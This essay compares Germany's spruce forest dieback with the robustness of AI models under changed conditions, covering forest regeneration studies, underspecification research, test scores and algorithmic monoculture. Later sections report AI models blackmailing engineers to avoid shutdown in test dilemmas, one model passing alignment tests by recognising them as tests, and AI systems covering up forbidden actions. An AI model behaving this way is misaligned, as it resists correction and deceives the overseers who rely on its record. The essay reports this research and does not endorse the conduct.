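*Patterns of early post-disturbance reorganization in Central European forests* (Seidl, Potterf and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches at 40 sites in northern Bavaria. Each site had three patches close together. On one, drought and beetles had killed trees between 2018 and 2020, and the owner had left the dead wood. On the second, the owner had cleared the dead trees and often planted new ones. The third was undisturbed and showed what the forest had been like before. In 2022 the team counted the trees on 1,244 plots of 2 by 2 metres.

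The disturbed patches had a median of 11,897 young trees per hectare, while foresters typically aim for about 2,500 when they plant. Only about one in eight of the uncleared patches fell below 2,500. Many of the young trees had a head start because they were already growing under the old trees before the old trees died.

To find out whether a patch was turning into a different forest, the researchers measured three features of its structure, such as the density of trees, and three of its species composition. They divided each change by the feature's normal variation in the undisturbed patch and kept the largest structural change, S, and the largest compositional change, C. The overall signal was

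RI = √(S² + C²)

A patch counted as returning to its old state if its RI was 1 or less. Of the 40 uncleared patches, 20 were returning, compared with 9 of the 40 cleared ones. Clearing and planting therefore made change more likely, and in former spruce forests the difference was mainly in the species. Keeping the largest of three values pushes RI upwards, so the study may overstate how many patches were changing. The comparison between cleared and uncleared patches is more reliable, because RI was calculated the same way for both.

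Spruce was the dominant species among the young trees on 28 of the 34 former spruce patches (82.4 percent). But it was less dominant than before, and only 12 of the patches were on course to become the same kind of forest again. Seidl and his colleagues consider this decline good news, because most of the sites were too low and warm for spruce.

The sites were small, however, averaging about two thirds of a hectare and reaching 2.25 hectares at most, so older trees stood close by. RI rose by 0.48 for each extra hectare, probably because larger clearings are hotter and drier. Applying these results to the huge bare slopes of the Harz would be risky, since the nearest beech there may be far away. The Umweltbundesamt considers it unlikely that forest will return by itself on all the damaged land.

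### Progress in the forest as a whole

According to the inventory, the area of broadleaved trees grew by 313,000 hectares between 2012 and 2022. Oak gained 11 percent and beech 8 percent. Conifers still cover slightly more than half of the forest area. Bauhus and colleagues attribute much of the recent change to drought and beetles, which removed spruce and let young broadleaved trees take over. We therefore can't tell from the inventory how much of the shift was deliberate.

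More than a quarter of the forest now has young trees growing under the old ones. Where the old trees are spruce, more than half of the young ones are spruce too, and most of these will be unsuited to their site in future. These figures are more worrying than those from the Bavarian patches because they cover the whole country. Unless foresters remove some of the young spruce or plant other species among them, beetles will have plenty of spruce to attack in the next outbreak.

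Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues to face “dramatic” decline of tree population*, the 2025 forest condition survey found damage on four out of five trees of the most common species. Hochschule Anhalt's *Waldmonitoring* (2026) compared 108 protected stands in Saxony-Anhalt with surveys from before the drought and found that the canopy had thinned but there were more young trees, including those of the main species.

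Ibisch, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Waldökosystembericht 2026*, mapped all of Germany's forest from satellite images for an alliance that includes Greenpeace. They found 4.3 million separate pieces with an average size of 2.71 hectares, as Gilcher (2026) reports in *Wälder in der Klimakrise*. Many young trees will therefore grow up near an edge, with little old forest to shelter them from heat and wind.

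### Few trees suit both today and 2100

To predict which trees will suit a site, researchers compare the climate where a species grows with the climate where it doesn't. They fit a model that estimates the chance of finding the species in a given climate, then apply it to the climate projected for later in the century. Kölling's climate envelopes were a simple version of this method. *EU-Trees4F, a dataset on the future distribution of European tree species* uses the method under two warming scenarios and concludes that the suitable areas of most European tree species will change substantially by 2100.

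A tree planted today also has to survive the years before 2100. Suppose 14 species suit a site now and 15 will suit it at the end of the century, but only 9 are on both lists. A forester who wants trees that can live through the whole period has at most 9 species to choose from, and fewer if any of those would fail in between.

Wessely, Essl and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 69 European species in *A climate-induced tree species bottleneck for forest management in Europe*. Even in the best case, the number of species that could survive in an average square kilometre fell by a third, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2024). University of Vienna's *How can forests be reforested in a climate-friendly way?* gives an average of nine suitable species, of which only about three are good for purposes such as timber supply and carbon storage. Seidl, who also worked on this study, warns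 in TUM's *Forests in climate stress* that some parts of Europe could run out of species for mixed forests.

Late frost is one reason a tree from a warmer country can fail in the meantime. Bolte and colleagues expect extreme cold to persist in Germany and do not expect a Mediterranean climate. *Shaping future forests*, a review of tree physiology, also identifies frost as a crucial factor for species brought from warmer, drier places. It notes that suitability models don't explicitly represent the processes inside a tree that determine whether it survives. Like Kölling's envelopes, the models can also underestimate how well trees will do when foresters protect them from competitors. Nine is therefore a rough average, and a forester needs to know the soil before choosing among the species.

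### Douglas fir and other introduced trees

Foresters can lengthen the list by bringing in trees from elsewhere. Europe has fewer native species to choose from than North America or Asia, partly because geography blocked the migration of trees, according to *Climate‐Driven Range Shifts Limit the Role of Non‐Native Trees for Adaptation Processes*. The Thünen researchers suggest Turkey oak and oriental beech from south-eastern Europe and beyond, and Douglas fir and red oak from North America. A smaller step is to keep native species but use seed from warmer regions, such as beech seed from the south.

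The case for Douglas fir is largely economic. It tolerates dry summers and produces softwood, which made up 93 percent of the wood that German industry turned into products in 2022. From 2003 to 2011, spruce, fir and Douglas fir together accounted for 60 to 65 percent of forest businesses' revenue on 35 to 40 percent of the area. Without a replacement for spruce, many owners may be unable to pay for conversion. By 2022, the area gained by Douglas fir and silver fir together equaled only 17 percent of the area spruce had lost.

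Conservationists fear that Douglas fir could push out native trees, but the inventory offers limited support for this, since the species has so far regenerated mainly under its own canopy. Introduced trees as a group rose from 8 to 9.3 percent of young growth between 2012 and 2022, but black cherry, which experts class as invasive, accounted for 83 percent of the increase. Concern about Douglas fir's effect on soil is better supported, because the tree takes up little nitrate, which can then build up in the soil water and speed up acidification.

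Disease threatens both native and introduced trees. An introduced fungus helped to shrink the area of ash, a native tree, by 22 percent in ten years, and no climate projection could have predicted this disease. A large area of Douglas fir would be exposed to similarly unpredictable diseases. Climate change also shifts the areas where introduced trees can grow, which limits how much they can help.

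The federal conditions allow up to 49 percent introduced trees if the state recommends them. But trees are classed as site-native based on the climate so far. An annex to the rules states that today's site-native trees fit the past or present climate and only "possibly" the future one, and it allows exceptions. A beech planted to meet the 51 percent rule may be a good choice, but meeting the rule doesn't show that the tree will suit the climate of 2090.

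### Whether one forecast repeats the old mistake

Foresters who planted spruce in 1955 assumed that the climate would stay the same. A forester who picks the best tree for one projection of 2100 assumes that this projection is correct. The second assumption has more science behind it, but both leave the forest dependent on a single future. Suppose that tree P does well under moderate warming and tree Q under severe warming, with these invented yields:

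| Planting | Moderate warming | Severe warming |
|---|---|---|
| P alone | 8 | 2 |
| Q alone | 3 | 7 |
| Half of each | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If m is the chance of moderate warming, P yields 2 + 6m on average, Q yields 7 − 4m, and the mixture yields 4.5 + m. P has the highest average when m is above one half, and Q has the highest when m is below one half. The mixture never beats both P and Q, so a forester who knew m and cared only about the average would plant a single species.

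The mixture is valuable because nobody knows m. A forester who estimates m at 70 percent expects 6.2 from P and 5.2 from the mixture, which is about 16 percent less. But if m is actually 30 percent, P averages 3.8 and the mixture 4.8. The mixture also raises the worst outcome from 2 to 4.5. These numbers leave out any protection that neighbouring trees of different species give one another.

Beech looked safe in Kölling's 2007 comparison but suffered in the drought too. Yet 73 percent of the young trees under beech forest are beech, and the share of beech stands that count as mixed has fallen slightly. Replacing spruce monocultures with beech monocultures would match the natural vegetation map better but would still leave the forest dependent on one species.

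#### Harvesting earlier

With a shorter rotation, the forester doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. A tree planted in 2026 has to last until 2126 on a 100-year rotation, but only until 2106 on an 80-year one. If stands are spread evenly across all ages, the shorter rotation also cuts the share of spruce old enough to attract beetles from 40 to 25 percent. Large sawmills also prefer logs of medium thickness. But the owner has to pay for new trees more often, and more of the land is open ground or young growth at any time. Old trees with hollows and dead branches, which many animals need, also become rarer.

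#### Letting the seedlings compete

With natural regeneration, the weather partly determines which trees make up the new forest. The undisturbed forests in Seidl's study had about 1,000 mature trees per hectare, while the disturbed patches had nearly 12,000 young ones. If the new forest ends up equally dense, about one young tree in twelve will survive. If 2,500 trees per hectare were planted instead, two in five would survive, so far fewer of the weakest could die. Seedlings that grow where they germinate also develop undisturbed roots, which may help them in a drought.

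However, this competition can only favour trees whose seeds are already there, and it selects for survival in the climate of the next few decades. Bauhus and colleagues therefore object to giving natural regeneration priority in subsidy rules. They cite Chakraborty and colleagues, who found that relying only on local seed could cut the carbon uptake of European forests by 34 to 41 percent in 2061–2080. BMUV's *Förderkriterien Klimaangepasstes Waldmanagement Plus*, the criteria for a newer federal programme, still give natural regeneration priority, provided that it produces the required mix of species.

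Birch and other pioneer trees let a forest owner postpone part of the choice of species. They shelter beech and oak seedlings from frost and heat, so the owner can add those species later, when more is known about the climate. But the owner cannot wait too long, because the forest may keep its composition for decades once a new canopy closes.

Deer also damage about a quarter of the young trees between 20 and 130 centimetres tall, and fences reduce the damage only slightly. They prefer maples and many other broadleaved trees that foresters want more of, and they eat spruce and pine least. Where there are many deer, a varied mix of seedlings can therefore turn back into a forest of spruce, pine and beech.

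## What the case implies for AI systems under changed conditions

The dieback looks like a warning about AI because foresters and AI developers both have to judge their trees and models by how they perform under conditions they can observe. Foresters can't test whether a tree would survive the climate of 2100, and AI developers can't collect an example of every situation in which people will use a model.

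Writers were already using German forestry as a warning against narrow targets before the spruces began to die in 2018. Kelly Sutton's *Seeing Like a State* (2017), a blog post about James C. Scott's book of the same name, compares German forestry to running a website only for page views, which rewards misleading headlines. Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalbaum*, an unsigned web page, applies the story to AI. In its version, the first generation of spruce flourished and the second died from exhausted soil, not from drought or beetles. We therefore have to work out for ourselves what the losses of 2018 to 2021 imply for AI.

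### From a good score to a safe model

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers and then usually score it on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training examples but played no part in the training. The argument starts from that score:

1. Developers select a model for its score on data they already have.
2. Several different models could reach about the same score.
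3. Models with the same score can perform differently on other data.
4. People will use the selected model under conditions that the data did not cover.
5. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the model is safe to use.

This conclusion concerns only what the score can prove, so it would hold even for a model that never failed. Concluding that a model will probably fail requires evidence of how models perform under new conditions, and forests can't provide that.

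A model could fail under new conditions even if no other model had matched its score, so the argument doesn't need the second and third premises. Those premises explain why developers can't solve the problem just by picking the model with the highest score.

More tests of the same kind don't solve it either. Suppose a model passes 10,000 test cases without a failure. By the same calculation as for the thirty quiet years of Czech weather, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03 percent of such cases. But if 1 percent of real uses are of a new kind, on which the model fails half the time, its overall failure rate could be

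0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0053

or about 0.5 percent, nearly 18 times the rate that the tests seemed to guarantee. The record of thousands of spruce stands that shared the same summers had this limitation too.

### How far the comparison fits

| | Lowland spruce | AI model | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Timber or income | Score on a set of examples | Yield tables left out stands that failed, but a test score counts every wrong answer |
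| Options | A few species and ways of planting them | Countless settings of the model's internal numbers | Foresters knew which species they were planting, but developers have to study a trained model to learn what they have made |
| Test record | Decades of growth in the old climate | Results on held-out examples | The forests' record included storms and beetle outbreaks, but held-out examples may contain nothing comparable |
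| New conditions | Hotter summers and drier air | New users, tasks, tools and data | Owners couldn't keep the new climate out, but developers can restrict how people use a model |

The weakness of a test score is that it covers only the kinds of example that somebody thought to collect.

The forests also gave more warning than a model might. Bavaria's foresters could see from their unplanned harvests that something was wrong, without knowing anything about climate change. A model that gets 98 percent of its test questions right could have a weakness and show no such sign of it.

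### Equal scores, different models

The second and third premises come from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, although other researchers had studied similar ideas before. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models with about the same error on held-out examples. Let R_P(f) be the average error of model f on the familiar data P, and R_Q(f) its average error on some other data Q. Two models f and g can then have

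R_P(f) ≈ R_P(g) but R_Q(f) ≠ R_Q(g)

Developers who measure only R_P have no reason to prefer f to g. Which one they get may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

The problem also arises in models far simpler than AI systems. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person initially passes the disease to β people a day and remains infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so it is impossible to tell the two epidemics apart from early case counts, even perfectly accurate ones. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected at once in the first epidemic and only 4.5 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which the predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

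They then looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image model, on the same pictures with the same settings, changing only the random starting numbers. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested every model on ordinary photographs, heavily distorted ones, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between the copies, in percentage points.

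| Test images | ResNet-50, average accuracy | BiT, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 24.5 percent, and a copy two standard deviations below it would score about 15 percent. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones, and neither did its score on a different kind of distortion.

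Pixelating the images lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, far more than the copies differed from one another. Underspecification explains those differences, but most of the loss came from a weakness that all 50 copies shared. A developer who had somehow picked the best copy would still have had a model that failed on most pixelated images.

The same team found a similar pattern in language. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and each was right 96.0 to 96.5 percent of the time. But the versions differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

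### Whether the spruce forests were underspecified

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a direct conflict between the score and the intended purpose. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a skin cancer diagnosis model that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower, and every copy trained for the highest score would have learned to use them.

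Lowland spruce is mostly a case of this kind. Spruce scored higher than beech because it grew faster and earned more. A forester who had planted the same land fifty times to maximize soil rent would have chosen spruce every time.

The self-seeded beech in South Baden after the war is a closer match to underspecification. Keeping it cost almost nothing, so a spruce stand with some beech might have had about the same expected return as a pure one but fared better in a beetle outbreak. The foresters evidently thought the returns differed, since they kept cutting the beech out.

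The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When the score conflicts with the purpose, a more robust choice lowers the score, much as planting species B meant a lower yield in the old climate. Many spruce owners faced this trade-off because they had no equally profitable alternative. When a training procedure is underspecified, it may already be able to produce a robust model with an equally good score. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could steer training towards such models without losing ordinary performance.

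### When better scores carry over

If models were like lowland spruce, the ones with the best scores on familiar data would often do worst on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the opposite in most of their image-recognition tests. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and scored them on familiar images and on images from a different source. The two accuracies rose together, closely following a line of the form

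Φ⁻¹(a_new) = m · Φ⁻¹(a_old) + c

where a_old and a_new are a model's accuracy on familiar and new data. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84.1 percent becomes 1. The numbers m and c depend on the pair of datasets.

In an invented example with m = 1 and c = −0.5, a model with 84.1 percent accuracy on familiar data gets 69.1 percent on new data, and one with 97.7 percent gets 93.3 percent. The more accurate model stays ahead and loses less accuracy, 4.4 points compared with 15.

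The fit was close, with an R² of 0.94 or higher for most pairs of datasets. One pair resembles a changing climate, because the familiar satellite images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the new ones from 2016 to 2018. For that pair, R² was 0.984 across 162 models. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on a large, general collection of images and 0.536 for the others.

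This evidence still doesn't make the score proof of safety. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, and although a developer can use the line to judge which of two models is better, they can't use it to estimate the size of the fall unless somebody has already tested models on that data. The pattern also failed to hold for models that detect tumours in images of breast tissue. On images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar images scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent. The main difference was how the new hospital stained and photographed its tissue, which a layperson might consider a smaller change than a move to new parts of the world.

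Miller and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues agree more than they seem to, because the first team compared models with very different scores and the second compared models with almost the same score. In the second team's results, BiT beat ResNet-50 on ordinary images and on every altered set, as the line would predict. A developer who replaces an old model with one that scores much higher on ordinary data can therefore expect some improvement on unfamiliar data too. The ordinary score helps little in choosing between two leading models that are half a point apart.

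A similar pattern appears in language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from earlier evidence that language models with better scores on familiar text also tend to do better on unfamiliar text. It then asks whether success on one unfamiliar dataset predicts success on another once that general tendency is removed. The measure for this is a partial correlation:

r = (r₁₂ − r₁₀ · r₂₀) / √((1 − r₁₀²)(1 − r₂₀²))

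Suppose that scores on two unfamiliar datasets each have a correlation of 0.9 with the score on the familiar dataset, and a correlation of 0.81 with each other. The two unfamiliar datasets seem closely related, but the partial correlation between them, controlling for the familiar score, is zero. Once the familiar score is known, passing one of the unfamiliar tests would not help predict the result on the other.

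A model that is robust to one change may not be robust to another. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable link between how well their copies of ResNet-50 handled one image distortion and how well they handled another. Similarly, spruce's resistance to frost and deer did not protect it from drought and beetles.

### How consistent the best models are

Results from 2026 are a better guide to current AI systems than results from the much weaker image models of 2020 and 2021. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 sets of four questions. Questions in the same set require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

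The best five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. The researchers then estimated how often each model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. For these five models, the estimates averaged 85.8 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

Small error rates add up over 16 tries, so some drop was inevitable. If errors were random, a model with 97.8 percent accuracy would get all 16 tries in a set right about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had that accuracy but completed 92.4 percent of the sets, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Testers can find a weakness more easily when it appears every time.

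But an error on one version was only a weak sign of errors on the others. Among the twelve best models, 61 to 85 percent of the sets with any error had errors on just one of the four versions. A tester who tried one version at random would have missed the error in those sets three times out of four.

These results measure consistency rather than distribution shift. The researchers tried to make the four versions equally difficult, and the world hadn't changed between them. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates don't represent everyday use. Individual volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original versions right, but nobody tested whether they would get all four versions right.

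The result most comparable to a change in conditions involves well-known riddles with an altered detail. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise instead of using the detail it was given. A forester's evidence takes eighty years to collect, but he makes a similar mistake if he recommends spruce because it has always done well on a site.

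### Training a model to behave well

A model can give correct answers and still do harm, so developers also train models to behave acceptably, which they call alignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In earlier tests, some AI models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown.

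The researchers think Claude 4 did this because most of its safety training consisted of conversations. That had been enough while people mainly used such models for chatting, but the tests gave the model software tools and let it act on its own, and the training covered too little of that. If they are right, this is a fairly close parallel to the spruce, because the training suited conditions that then changed.

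To correct the misbehavior, researchers first trained Claude on thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test. They later tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three test scenarios. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
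|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that also discuss ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training did equally well on the test. In a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of situations, the advice-trained model did best overall, whereas training on test-like dilemmas hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits.

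The advice worked only when its quality was high. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't make examples useful. The researchers believe the advice teaches the reasons for good behaviour, which would explain why it carries over, but that explanation is harder to verify than the result.

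Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe something close to underspecification in this kind of training. They trained models on different documents before the alignment stage, then on identical examples of good behaviour, and the models could still end up with different values. The examples evidently did not determine which values a model would adopt, although the researchers introduced the difference deliberately.

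Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic who studies the models closely, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an estimate from one experiment. If he is right, the advice training is an encouraging exception, or at least a sign that the method matters a great deal.

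*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence that training for a test score doesn't have to produce a narrow improvement. In the study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery, by raising scores on several safety tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

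This result may differ from that of Kutasov's first remedy partly because several tests are harder to satisfy with a narrow trick than one. The ten problems were also well understood, and another test for deception is a milder change than a new way of using the model. Developers still can't assume that the effects of training will carry over to new conditions. OpenAI has warned that models which seem aligned in training and internal tests may not be robustly aligned in real use. Bad behaviour can also carry over. OpenAI points to research in which training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made them misbehave widely.

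### How a model differs from a tree

Foresters could plant spruce in the wrong climate, but they couldn't give it deeper roots, because evolution had already shaped the tree. Developers shape the model itself, so it can fit accidental features of its training data, such as the ink around a lesion, more closely than any tree fits a yield table. Developers can also train for robustness directly, as in the advice experiments.

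AI developers can also test far more quickly than foresters. A forester needs most of a century to complete one rotation, while D'Amour and colleagues put 50 copies of a model through a series of artificial changes. Forest researchers can also simulate new conditions, but the roof experiments in the Rosalia Mountains couldn't reproduce a mass beetle attack. Tests of AI systems have the same limitation if nobody thought to include the decisive condition.

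A developer can also replace a faulty model quickly, whereas a forest owner who loses an 80-year-old stand has to wait decades for another. But replacement helps only after someone has noticed the fault, so it protects well against frequent small errors but poorly against a single error that does great damage.

Researchers can also look inside a model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that the mechanisms by which a language model reaches its answers can help predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. If such methods become reliable, a developer could find a weakness before changed conditions expose it. Lindsey describes a growing need for them, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this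 way, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes.

A model's record may be less trustworthy than a tree's in one respect, because a model can recognize that it is being tested, while a spruce kept dry under a roof can't tell the experiment from a drought. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken this recognition, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

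Kutasov and colleagues attribute the same model's near-zero blackmail rate to its training on dilemmas like those in the test. Both explanations could be right, for instance if that training also taught the model to recognize such tests. Either way, its good record was partly a product of the testing, and in unfamiliar scenarios it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A capable model can also change the conditions it meets. The spruces did this to a small extent, because they fed the beetles that went on to attack their neighbours. But a model that works through a long task takes actions, and each action affects what it faces next. If every step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a situation unlike any in its training, a task of 50 steps has a chance of

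1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

of reaching one. Developers might find no fault in any single step and still underestimate the risk of the whole task. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A model that hides what it did damages the evidence by which people judge it, and nothing in the forests corresponds to that.

### Which claims about AI the forests can support

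The dieback is a good illustration of the claims that a long record under one set of conditions reveals little about performance under another, and that an objective can leave out the failures that later matter most. Neither claim depends on the spruce case. Research on AI models directly supports the first, including results on distorted photographs and tissue images.

The spruce dieback is perhaps more useful as a lesson about institutions. Foresters had warned against pure spruce, and the people in charge still acted too slowly. AI developers have also publicly described the limits of their own tests, so the danger is known. The documented failure in forestry makes a similar outcome in AI easier to imagine, though AI companies can change their products much faster than foresters can change a forest.

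In most of the tests by Miller and colleagues, models with better scores also did better on new data. The spruce case therefore can't support the claim that higher scores make AI systems more fragile, even though fast growth and vulnerability often went together in lowland spruce. We also can't use the loss of 18.6 percent of Germany's spruce to predict how often a model will fail, since that figure depended on beetles, storms and the age of the trees.

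The spruce dieback also provides no evidence about whether more capable AI systems will have harmful aims. That evidence has to come from the models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The spruces also had a good record before they failed, but they had no aims, and the same trees met a new climate, whereas the worry about AI is partly that the systems themselves will change.

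## Correlated failure in uniform forests and in shared AI models

Failures are correlated when the parts of a system fail together more often than they would by chance. This can happen because the parts share a weakness or because one part passes damage to the next. An AI model that fails in one office does limited damage, but if thousands of offices use the same model, it can fail in all of them in the same week, much as spruce died in several German states within the same few years.

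### Shared weakness and spread

The dieback involved both a common shock and contagion. Drought weakened spruces in stands hundreds of kilometres apart because they all had shallow roots, and beetles then spread from tree to tree. A lone spruce in a beech forest went through the same drought as one in a plantation, but fewer beetles were likely to reach it.

Variety helps against a common shock because some of the parts are not vulnerable to it. If a drought kills every spruce and no beech, a forest with equal numbers of each loses half its trees. The loss is the same whether the two species grow side by side or in separate blocks.

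Variety limits spread by putting obstacles between the vulnerable parts, so their arrangement matters. Suppose each infested tree in a pure spruce forest sends out enough beetles to kill four more, and the beetles land on trees at random. If only one tree in five is a spruce, each infested tree leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the outbreak dies out. In this example, the outbreak grows only if spruces make up more than 25 percent of the trees. Real beetles seek out spruces, so the true threshold is probably much lower.

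A measure can reduce one kind of failure and do nothing about the other. In the Austrian simulation, beetle damage was lowest when pure spruce grew in clumps too far apart for beetles to fly between them. A drought severe enough to kill spruce without beetles would still kill all the clumps.

### Why more of the same adds little

Suppose a forest owner has n stands. The yearly loss in each stand has variance σ², and the losses in any two stands have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by n²:

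Var = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With σ² = 1, the variance is:

| Number of stands | No correlation | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

If the correlation between stands is 0.5, an owner of 100 stands who buys 900 more of the same kind reduces the variance by less than 1 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 with the original 100 stands would reduce the variance to 0.2575, or by about half. Both steps leave the average loss unchanged and affect only how far a bad year departs from it.

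The formula also can't be used to calculate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs do not determine this rate. For example, suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three are wrong on 12.5 percent of questions if their errors are fully independent, on 25 percent if the number of wrong models is always odd, and on none if it is always even.

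### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

In an "algorithmic monoculture", many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual fear is that the algorithm will fail everywhere when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even if conditions stay the same and the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

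In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator instead, it has a chance to find someone the algorithm underrated.

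Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two barely worth hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, among others, to represent ranking errors. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 for an evaluator and 0.45 for the algorithm, the evaluator puts the outstanding candidate first 57.1 percent of the time and the algorithm 60.5 percent.

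| Rankings in use | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate evaluators | 44.2% each | 88.4% |
| One algorithm, one evaluator | 46.5% with the algorithm, 43.0% with the evaluator | 89.5% |
| The same algorithm twice | 43.9% each | 87.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than when they used their own evaluators.

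Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen for evaluators of any accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm ranks less accurately. These conditions do not always hold, and under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm.

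The harm also tends to be small. In one of their examples, the firms' total benefit falls by about 4 percent. In the example above, the shared algorithm beats two evaluators once it ranks the outstanding candidate first more than about 62 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

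Spruce owners had a similar conflict between private and shared interests. An owner who planted spruce next to a neighbour's spruce earned the income but raised the neighbour's risk of beetle infestation.

### Rejected by every employer

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied monoculture in real decisions, using about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applicants using online games. It usually built a separate model for each position, but 42 models served more than one company.

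The models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average, and 4 percent of the people who applied to ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten decisions were independent, that average rate would lead to about one applicant in 6,000 being rejected for all ten. This comparison exaggerates the effect of monoculture, because some positions are stricter than others and some applicants are less suitable. But the researchers also found more blanket rejection than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large firms, by contrast, the rate of blanket rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

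The same researchers then ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have passed at least one. Applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the rate of rejection from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 positions if the decisions were independent.

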